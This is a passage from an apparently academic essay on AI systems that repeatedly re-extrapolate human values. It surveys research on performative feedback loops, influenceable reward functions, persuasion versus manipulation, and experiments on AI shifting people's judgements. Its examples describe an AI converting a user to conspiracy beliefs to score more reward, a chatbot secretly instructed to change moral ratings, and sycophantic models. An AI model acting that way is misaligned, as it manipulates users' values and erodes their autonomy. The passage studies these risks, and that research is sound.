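One option is to wait until people have finished reacting before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who learned about each new scoring model at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest group reduced the number of retrainings when responses were mild to moderate, but it always made the whole process take longer. For an AI that serves human values, the slowest group might be people whose outlook was formed fifty years ago. Waiting for them to finish reacting would leave the AI acting on an old extrapolation for decades. Hibbard wanted updates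 to prevent this.

### Just past the threshold

Retraining can fail when εβ/γ is 1 or more, and in general no other method should be expected to find a stable point quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding one becomes *PPAD-complete* just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but seem to have no efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. How far above 1 εβ/γ must be before the problem becomes this hard depends on the precision required.

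The result holds even for squared-error loss and straight-line responses. The one-number model takes a single line of algebra to solve, but the problem becomes hard when there are many quantities, each with limits to its range. Some will end up at a limit and others in between, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that works by retraining needs exponentially many rounds. If the ratio is above 1 by a small enough margin, though, they have an efficient method for finding an approximately stable point.

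One way around this is to accept a mixture of answers. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use *no-regret* learning, in which the learner's average loss over many rounds is no worse than that of the best single choice it could have made throughout. They prove that picking at random from all the models such a learner has used gives an approximately stable mixture, and that the approximation improves as the average regret shrinks. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. Their responses can be strong or discontinuous and, in a version for populations with memory, can depend on every earlier model.

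Ordinary retraining can become a no-regret method by fitting all the data collected so far instead of only the latest. In the one-number loop with s = −1, an AI that averaged all the data it had seen would answer 0, 10, 5, 5 and stay at 5.

The election example is less reassuring. In it, a forecast of at least half produces a result of 0, and a lower forecast produces 1. Retraining on the latest result gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Retraining on the average of all results gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, which approach one half, but the election results still alternate between 0 and 1. An AI that averaged over past runs might therefore report steady values while people swung as widely as before.

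Averaging does not stop a runaway either. At s = 1.2, it slows the growth so much that the hundredth answer is only about 87 hours, but the answers keep rising until they reach a limit. The AI would also give less and less weight to the living, since the hundredth population it read would count for only a hundredth of the average.

A mixture makes sense for a school system that can use different models for different students. It is harder to apply to decisions that everyone shares. An AI could try different policies in different regions or alternate between them over time, but decisions such as whether to abolish death or settle Mars cannot be split this way.

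In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cut the required number of rounds to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of settings in the model and ε is now the permitted error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. They had in mind companies that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. An AI that extrapolated values every twenty years, with a hundred settings and a permitted error of 1%, would need about 460 runs, ignoring constant factors, which would take more than 9,000 years.

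The same paper connects the mixture to the older theory by showing that if the ratio εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the settings of the models in a suitable mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can swing forever.

### Do these results apply to values?

Saying that a loop is converging requires a way to measure distance. A bank can compare two sets of model settings number by number, but values have no agreed scale. Armstrong's formula does not work here because these proofs need a distance that is the same in both directions.

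The choice of scale can decide whether a loop appears to settle. Let x be how far people's support for government by AI is from its fixed point, and y how far their trust in AI is from its own. Suppose that

x(n+1) = 0.5x + 2y

y(n+1) = 0.5y

Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the pair goes to (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.0625), and eventually approaches zero. With the ordinary measure of distance, the first run roughly doubles the distance from the fixed point, so the test for convergence fails. If one unit of trust counts as much as ten units of support, every run reduces the distance and the test succeeds, even though the people are the same. Before applying the theory, someone has to make a value judgment about how much a change in one value matters compared with a change in another.

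A smooth response is also doubtful. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. People can also change their values abruptly, as in a religious conversion. A large population may still respond smoothly if its members convert at different times, because the total then changes by small amounts. But the AI could bring the jumps back if it acts only when agreement passes some level, because one more person's assent can then change the world for everybody.

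No-regret learning doesn't need a smooth response, but it does need a loss that the learner can observe. A bank, for example, finds out whether a borrower repaid, but nobody observes what a population would have wanted after fifty more years of thought. An AI would have to use a substitute such as votes or ratings, and even if it achieved no regret in predicting those, it could still be wrong about what the population would have wanted.

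The theory also assumes that the loss function stays the same between rounds. Brown and colleagues note that an institution controls its loss function but has no clear way to verify how sensitive people are. In re-extrapolation, the standard for a good extrapolation plays the role of the loss function, and Yudkowsky expected people's volition to rewrite that standard. Each rewrite could move the fixed point or change the gain, so a loop that had nearly settled under one standard might begin to swing under the next.

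## Whose values should judge a change the AI caused

Repeated runs might converge at a point where people are content with everything the AI has done, even though the people it started with would have been appalled. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, formalizes this kind of disagreement between earlier and later selves and compares eight ways to resolve it.

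### Values that the AI can change

Researchers often model an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, and a fixed rule gives it a score, or reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a person whose judgements can change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
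- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. A state of mind, θ, includes values, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- r_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in state of mind θ, gives to that step.

The AI's action therefore affects both what happens and who will judge it. In the re-extrapolation loop, the response function R has the same role as T. A person in one state of mind can also judge what should happen to them in another, as when someone sober asks friends not to let them drive home drunk.

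If the person would judge the same plan best in every state of mind they could reach, the AI can follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no such plan exists.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out as a sceptic about conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him a sceptic or turns him back into one. The two Bobs give these rewards:

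| | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each Bob has views about both situations. The sceptic does not want the content even if he becomes a believer, and the believer wants it even if he loses his belief.

Suppose the AI plans ten steps ahead and Bob judges each step by the values he holds at the time. If the AI always shows him conspiracy content, the first step scores −100, because he is still a sceptic, and the other nine score 100 each. The total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, or 100 in total, so the AI turns him into a believer. If it planned only two steps ahead, it would leave him alone, because conspiracy content would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20. With three or more steps, his later approval outweighs his first objection.

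Suppose we judge all ten steps by Bob's initial values. If he began as a sceptic, showing him the content scores −1,000 and doing nothing scores 100, so the AI leaves him alone. If he began as a believer, showing him the content scores 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000, so the AI keeps him a believer. Even if he became a sceptic, the AI would convert him again over his objections. This way of scoring protects whatever values he started with, which is a small case of lock-in.

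Scoring each step by the values the person holds at that step can even favor an action the person opposes both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 before the AI has changed them, and 25 and 20 afterwards, so both versions of the person prefer inaction. Yet ten steps of influence score 0 + 9 × 20 = 180, while ten steps of inaction score 50, because the changed person scores both options higher.

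### Eight possible judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

- *Real-time reward* uses the person's judgement at each step. It can reward the AI for making people easier to please, and recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it.
- *Final reward* uses the judgement of the person at the end. Earlier selves have no say, so the AI would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead.
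- *Initial reward* uses the judgement of the person at the start. It can lock in their values, or sacrifice their later happiness to an ambition they have lost.
- *Natural-shifts reward* judges each step by the values the person would have had by then without the AI. It allows for ordinary growth but not for the AI helping people to grow further, and it can still lead to harmful influence.
- *Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's judgement at each step, but permits only plans under which their values change exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing qualifies.
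- *Myopic reward* considers only the next step. This rules out long campaigns of manipulation, but also much useful planning, and some tricks, such as clickbait, work in a single step.
- *Privileged reward* uses one chosen state of mind throughout. CEV belongs here, with an idealised state that nobody will actually reach. Someone has to choose the right state, and serving its wishes may still push people away from it.
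- *ParetoUD*, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, permits a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. It then rules out any plan that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another. When selves disagree as sharply as the two Bobs, only inaction may pass.

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes two of the faults easier to see. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because his younger self would have wanted it. Under natural-shifts reward, it does the same, because without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

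ParetoUD does better with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both would prefer the other career to staying undecided. The AI may therefore encourage Taylor to take up either.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real people. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could still make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage, without a complete theory, to help friends and children whose values are changing.

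### What changes when the AI reads people again

In Hibbard's design, present people rate possible futures until the next update. This resembles initial reward, but with a new judge at every run. Within a run, the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, but its side effects still help determine who the next judge is.

Suppose Bob is a sceptic when the AI first reads him and becomes a believer by accident. An AI that kept to its first reading would do nothing, and he would return to scepticism. An AI that re-read him would find a believer and show him conspiracy content from then on. If Bob instead began as a believer and recovered by accident, the AI that kept to its first reading would convert him again, and the AI that re-read him would leave him alone. Re-reading Bob therefore helps him if changes between runs tend to be improvements, and harms him if they tend to be mistakes.

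The AI could also change Bob's values by accident. For example, it might take over the care of his elderly mother, and he might spend his free evenings in a forum full of conspiracy theorists and come to believe them. The AI gains nothing from his conversion, but when it next re-runs the extrapolation, it would still serve the Bob who holds these beliefs. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence. They note that other researchers have hoped accidental influence would be milder than deliberate manipulation, but that it isn't in many realistic settings, including a simulated recommender system.

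An extrapolator would do better with Bob than a system that took his ratings at face value. If it had evidence that the conspiracy theories were false, it could work out what he would want if he didn't believe them. Re-running the extrapolation would also let Derek give up poetry, because the next run would show that he hated it. But if giving it up brought his ambition back, the AI would push him into poetry again, and its answers would oscillate.

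Repeated updates can also bring back an incentive that no single update seems to have. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses only the next video but predicts how long each choice will keep a user watching over a whole session. They prove that, with accurate enough predictions, repeatedly deploying and retraining this system leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session. A re-extrapolating AI could have this problem if its developers kept adjusting it to raise people's satisfaction years later. Each run might ignore its effect on future judges, but the adjustments could still favour versions that made those judges easier to satisfy.

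### People as they would have been without the AI

One remedy is to compare how people change with how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from that *natural reward evolution*. An AI could then avoid counting approval it had created as success, while still allowing people to grow up and change their minds.

This comparison requires defining what it would mean for the AI to do nothing. A recommender has to show people something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it, but they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For an AI that runs hospitals, doing nothing might mean either that human staff had run them all along or that every hospital machine had stopped this morning. People's values would change very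 differently in the two cases.

The AI then needs an estimate of how people would have turned out without its influence. For a single service, researchers could stop a randomly chosen group from using it and compare them with its users. The comparison becomes less informative as AI spreads, because people in the group still talk to users, read what AI systems have written and live under governments that AI has helped to elect. If AI influenced everyone, there would be no unaffected group to compare with, and the baseline would be purely a forecast.

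The forecast would get worse over time. Fifty years after the first run, it would have to include wars that never happened and children who were never born. Many living people would exist only because the AI had indirectly caused their parents to meet, so they would have no counterparts in a world without the AI.

Some questions would also have no counterpart in a world without AI. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI changes what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "fairness". Once millions of people write with AI, for example, it matters ethically whether a human wrote a text, which few people had reason to ask before. The paper concludes that retraining on new preferences can't solve this, because people would express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong if the extrapolation is re-run decades later, since people invent new concepts. But the better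 their concepts suited a world full of AI, the harder it would be to say what the same people would have thought without it.

Restarting the forecast at each run would keep it short, but would treat all earlier influence as natural. Suppose Bob is already a believer at the start of a new ten-step forecast. Without the AI, he would be a believer at the first step and a sceptic at the other nine, so those selves judge the respective steps. The best plan is to show him conspiracy content once more and then stop, which scores 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Stopping immediately scores −100 + 9 × 10 = −10. If the AI restarts the forecast at every step, it reaches the same conclusion each time and never stops showing him the content.

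Even a perfect baseline would show only how far the AI had changed people's values, not whether the changes were good. Without the AI, people might have become crueller or forgotten something important, so someone would still have to decide which changes to welcome.

### Education, persuasion and manipulation

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want this now but would be glad of it once she felt energetic. Carroll and colleagues give her the same rewards as Bob, with nudging in place of conspiracy content. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, yet any rule based only on the rewards must treat the two cases alike. The difference has to come from something other than the rewards, such as how the change came about.

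*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. This rules out both manipulating people and freezing their values, but it requires a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Suppose someone gives up eating meat after taking a course that presented several views, listening to a friend's argument, watching a moving advertisement, or using a news feed that secretly hid every opposing article. We can compare these influences by asking whether the person could see what was happening, check the reasons and stop if they wanted to. The course does well on this test and the secret filter does badly. The advertisement is harder to judge because it works openly but gives the person little to check.

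The test becomes difficult when the persuader is far more capable than the listener. Yudkowsky thought the order in which people hear arguments might affect their conclusions. If it does, an AI could choose the order that leads someone to a particular conclusion, using only true statements and sound arguments, while the person felt free to disagree throughout.

People also accept some changes to their values that they did not freely choose. Small children do not consent to their education, and emigrants tend to absorb some of the values of their new country. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. They conclude that influence is unavoidable and not always bad, so designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it.

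*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, sets criteria for judging individual cases. It does not count a change as value distortion if the AI helped a user express a value they already held, or corrected a factual mistake that their old view depended on. It also excludes regret about an action that merely turned out badly. These distinctions are sensible, but the first is hard to apply to an AI that tells people what they would want on reflection, because they may feel they have discovered a value they already held when they have adopted a new one.

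The criteria also require the distortion to come from the AI during the conversation being labelled. This makes sense for labelling conversations, but an AI that re-runs the extrapolation could influence people for decades without talking to them. Someone who grew up under its first answer would bring the resulting values to every later conversation, where they would look like the person's own.

### Asking people before and after

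The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended *nudges*, such as listing healthy food first on a menu, which steer people's choices without removing any options. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off because of it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this is the judgement people would make after the nudge if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought.

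The test amounts to extrapolating the later self, so a change can pass by altering the values that the test relies on. Better extrapolation can't repair this weakness. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad they adopted, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed their values. An extrapolator could free Bob from a false conspiracy theory, but this parent has made no mistake about the facts, so more knowledge and reflection would not make them regret the adoption.

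Pettigrew also describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, because she will love the child and would not exchange them for another, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

Removing irrational habits of thought also requires a theory of which habits are irrational. Suppose someone prefers to pay £140 a month into a pension because they care much less about their distant future, and the government nudges them to pay £200 instead. Their idealised self would approve of the nudge if this attitude is irrational, but might object if it is reasonable. Two extrapolators could therefore agree on every fact about this person and still return different answers.

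One improvement is to require a person's approval both before and after the change. The childless person would object beforehand, so the nudge would fail this test. According to Carroll and colleagues, ParetoUD extends the idea to plans with many steps and many possible selves. But requiring approval from both selves gives the earlier one a veto, which could block moral progress just as a powerful Last Judge could. Pettigrew thinks the simple before-and-after test fails, and prefers to give weight to the values a person holds at different times.

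### Giving each self some weight

Parfit discussed a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to aims they will have later. Re-extrapolation applies a similar rule to a population, but with more informed aims, since each run starts from the values people hold at the time. On Parfit's *self-interest theory*, people should instead do what is best for them over their whole lives. But if their values change, it isn't clear which values should determine what is best. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because every judgement happens at a particular moment.

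The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that some decisions change people so much that they leave no stable basis for a rational choice. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is more hopeful. He treats a person as a collective of selves with different values that must decide together. According to a University of Bristol description of his book, he takes a weighted average of their values, and much of the book is about how to choose the weights.

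A simple version of this idea gives sceptical Bob weight w and believing Bob weight 1 − w. At each step, the weighted scores are:

conspiracy content: −100w + 100(1 − w)

doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w)

With equal weights, turning Bob into a believer scores 0 and doing nothing scores −45, so the AI converts him. It does nothing only if the sceptic has more than about 65% of the weight. At equal weights, the believer's preference outweighs the sceptic's because his two scores are 200 points apart and the sceptic's are only 110 apart.

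This makes the result depend on whether the two Bobs use the same scale. Sceptical Bob could protect himself by scoring the content −1,000 instead of −100, but believing Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing new weights at every decision could make the AI's plans inconsistent, even if each set of weights looked reasonable.

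In re-extrapolation, the weights would determine how much earlier populations could restrain later ones. Giving all the weight to the first population makes its values permanent, and giving it all to the latest lets the AI's influence count in full. Splitting the weight among populations would let people change their minds, but earlier values would still count against the change.

### Limiting influence without choosing one judge

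Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' framework. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, but their claim that inaction always satisfies it is too strong. Inaction passes the first part of the test because it is always at least as good as itself, but it fails the second part if every self would prefer something else, as Taylor's selves would.

Their alternative is for the AI to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They also model beliefs separately, which could help to tell whether someone's values have changed or they have been deceived. One limit restricts conflict between the layers. For example, someone might work longer hours to support their family until the work damaged their family life. The AI should help them notice this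 and change the goal.

Another limit requires that the changed person not be too dissatisfied when looking back. On its own, this limit would let the AI create its own approval, as final reward does. The limit on inner conflict would not necessarily prevent this. In Armstrong's example, someone who stops caring about cultures has less inner conflict than before and would be satisfied afterwards. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to restrict how far the AI shifts people's preferences and beliefs, but someone would have to set those restrictions.

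Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose making the protection of people's long-term control over their lives a separate goal, even if people get less of what they currently want. This avoids having to decide whether Bob should be a sceptic or a believer. The AI would have to leave him able to change his mind, and a constant supply of conspiracy content makes that harder. But people can value commitments that reduce their options, such as joining a monastery, so the AI would need to know which losses of freedom they had reason to accept.

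*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more strongly an AI shapes what people want, the more it should have to disclose its influence, let people challenge it and make its effects reversible. The paper also calls for measures of well-being that do not depend on people's use of the system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly treats a legitimate way to challenge important decisions as a requirement for any solution, rather than a preference to weigh against efficiency.

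The AI could test for reversibility before each re-extrapolation by suspending some of its activities for a while and seeing whether people's values changed back. Bob would become a sceptic again after one step without conspiracy content, so the AI would know not to rely on his judgement as a believer. The AI would learn less about someone who had lived with it since birth, because that person would have no earlier outlook to return to.

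## How far AI systems move the values they are read from

Nobody has run a full extrapolation of a population's values, so all the evidence on how strong the feedback is is indirect. Researchers have measured parts of the loop, such as how much an AI exaggerates what it learns from people, how far people's judgements move after they use it, and how long the change lasts. Others have replaced the people with language models, which lets them repeat a loop many times.

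### A small bias that grows inside the machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a bias passing from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

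The network amplified the bias because people's answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. If the data contain no other information, always choosing the more common answer gives the fewest mistakes.

An extrapolator could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 53% of people lean towards allowing some practice, but their statements about it are so muddled that they barely distinguish one person from another. An AI that returned only the most likely answer for each person might report that nearly everyone was in favour. Yudkowsky's extrapolator would report probabilities, so the near-even split would remain visible.

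Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On their own, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. Participants who had studied the original answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, and the people who then worked with those participants stayed close to 51%. People switched their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Human answers had more influence when people thought they came from a machine. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, people switched in 32% of disagreements, and "more sad" answers rose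 from 49.0% to 54.6% over the session.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. A program whose estimates were on average 25 points too high shifted theirs by about 2 points over 30 trials. In a follow-up, 50 people spent five blocks of trials with a biased program, and their bias reached about 5 points. An accurate program reduced the average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two programs had equally strong effects, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking people how much an AI has changed them could therefore underestimate the influence of a biased one.

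The researchers also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. People who saw these pictures began to pick white men more often when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, but people who saw abstract patterns did not.

These are mostly questions of fact, and an extrapolator with the facts could correct the answers. The AI might then change people's volition much less than it changes their opinions. The face and dot experiments also measured people while they were still working with the AI, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain years later.

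### Moral judgements two weeks later

How long an effect lasts matters if decades pass between runs. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly, from 1 to 9. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them returned and were tested again.

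The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had any ratings below 5. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

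Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation, so it is safer to conclude that the effect had not faded. They contrast this with earlier research, done with different methods, in which people's conformity to one another's opinions wore off within about three days.

Regression to the mean might also explain part of the change. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people answer again, even if nothing happens in between. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this because ratings of the acts they covered started near the middle. The paper reports that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

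The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender. Its overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks, although people it had urged to be stricter did ask for more punishment by then. An extrapolator based on immorality ratings would therefore measure a larger change in people's values than one based on the punishments they chose.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The experiment shows that people can move in either direction. But the chatbot that tried to persuade them was deliberately arguing against their views, so the experiment does not show which way an AI would move people if it were trying to serve their values.

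An AI that flatters its users would probably move them further in the direction they already lean. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading AI models commonly flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Such responses could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more trusting of the AI and dependent on it. An AI that then read these people's values might conclude that they cared less about reconciliation and wanted to use the AI more. If it acted on that conclusion, it would strengthen both tendencies.

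### When everyone consults an AI that learns from everyone

Experiments on individuals leave out the AI's side of the loop, in which it learns from people it has already influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models both sides. In its model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, they gather a little evidence of their own and tell the AI what they now believe. The AI pools these beliefs and reports the result, and people adjust their beliefs towards it.

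Their mistake is to treat the AI's report as independent evidence. It already contains what they told it, so they count the same evidence again each time it comes round. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

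(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by the two weights is 1 or less, everyone's belief eventually approaches the truth, but above 1, everyone becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, a weight of 0.1 on each side reaches this threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At 0.2 on each side, every round trip quadruples the recycled confidence.

The threshold looks like the one for retraining, but here crossing it makes the answer stop changing. Confidence in accidental errors from the early evidence grows so high that later evidence can't correct them.

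The model probably overstates the danger for large groups because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. They also point out that fact-checking, and abilities that an AI gains without learning from people, counteract lock-in. The model assumes that there is a correct answer and that people's own evidence supports it, but there may be no such answer when the question is what to value.

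They then looked for signs of the loop in a public dataset of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. They could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned downwards at each one.

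This is weak evidence that AI changed anyone's values, because a person who writes less about religion may just be using the chatbot for other things. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, their main measure of diversity also fell after new versions arrived, but not by a statistically significant amount. They call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments as the next step, such as one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users and not others.

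### Nine simulated centuries

Qiu had earlier helped to build a test that includes the whole loop, with language models in place of people. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 further on that century's texts to represent its people. They used a questionnaire of 5,104 items to summarise each model's values as 19 numbers.

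An AI then moved through history one century at a time, learning from the preferences of each stand-in. One method, which the paper calls "lifelong", aligned the AI to the latest preferences. The other, called "extrapolative", predicted later preferences and aligned the AI to those. If w(n) is a preference in century n, the most successful version of this method chose its predictions so that

w(n+1) − 2w(n) + w(n−1) = 0

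The method continues the latest trend in a straight line. If support for some practice has risen from 50% to 55%, the method predicts 60% for the next century and 65% for the one after, and it aligns the AI to 65%.

The prediction is very different from volition, because it estimates what people will come to want, whether or not they are wiser by then. If a society had been growing crueller, the AI would aim for more cruelty. The scoring has a similar weakness, because it measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries and so counts any lasting change as an improvement.

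In one of the tests, the AI could influence the values it learned from. After each century, the researchers also trained the stand-in on the AI's output, so the next stand-in reflected both history and the AI. They scored how close the stand-ins came to the values of later centuries. With DPO, a training method that learns directly from people's preferences, extrapolation scored 38.96 and following the latest values scored 36.65. With RLHF, which first builds a separate model of what people prefer, following the latest values scored 38.65. The extrapolating AIs could not finish the RLHF version because the training had damaged their ability to follow instructions.

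Changing the training method helped almost as much as extrapolating. In a test of anticipating future values without any feedback, extrapolation with DPO scored about 30, slightly worse than the 31.7 for simply following. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and their own checks suggest that the stand-ins reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent. The texts were also almost entirely in English.

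The extrapolative method has a more basic problem when an AI influences the people whose values it reads. Suppose the AI caused the rise from 50% to 55%. The method would treat the rise as a historical trend and aim for 65%. A five-point change in people would then move the AI's target by 15 points, whereas following would move it by only five. Predicting where people are going can therefore raise the gain sharply unless the AI first removes its own effect from the trend.

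### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had language models revise themselves without people involved. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It drafted a prompt, tested it on a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. Six models did this under three sets of instructions: to do whatever they liked, to become happier, or to become better. Stroganov ran each combination three times, for 54 runs in all.

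In 31 of the runs, the model declared that it had converged. Whether it did so depended more on the model than on the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. Stroganov let one of the GPT-4o runs continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped. In one run aimed at becoming happier, Gemini-3 Pro kept inventing characters for itself, such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each criticised the one before, and the main characters came back every four or five versions, so the run oscillated without any outside influence.

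Stroganov also searched the prompts for words related to four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these disappeared from one version to the next. GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro added and removed value words at a fairly steady rate, so a missing value could return. Armstrong thinks this is unlikely when people drop a value to become more consistent. The Claude models mostly lost words by making their prompts shorter. One Sonnet run ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

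A missing word does not prove that a model has lost a value. Sonnet's eight words do not mention helpfulness, but Sonnet found no loss of ability when it tested them. Changes to a prompt can also have no visible effect. Stroganov compared GPT-4o's answers before and after 20 of its revisions. GPT-4o also judged the answers, without being told which was newer. It did not reliably favor either answer in any of the 20 cases, even though it had described its changes as improvements. When an AI re-runs an extrapolation, a change in the answer's wording might likewise not affect what the AI does.

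The results showed signs of attractors. Stroganov compared the sets of values mentioned in pairs of final prompts, dividing the number they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, a modest difference but too large to put down to chance. For the five models still available, the final prompts were also closer to the model's own description of its values from before the process began than to the other models' descriptions.

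That last result is one reason not to apply the findings to people. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the trained model, which can pull every new version back towards the same values. Human nature may pull people back in a similar way, but thirty years of a different life will change a person far more than a new prompt changes a model. The models also wrote and judged their own revisions, whereas people argue with one another about theirs and live with the results.

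### Simulated societies

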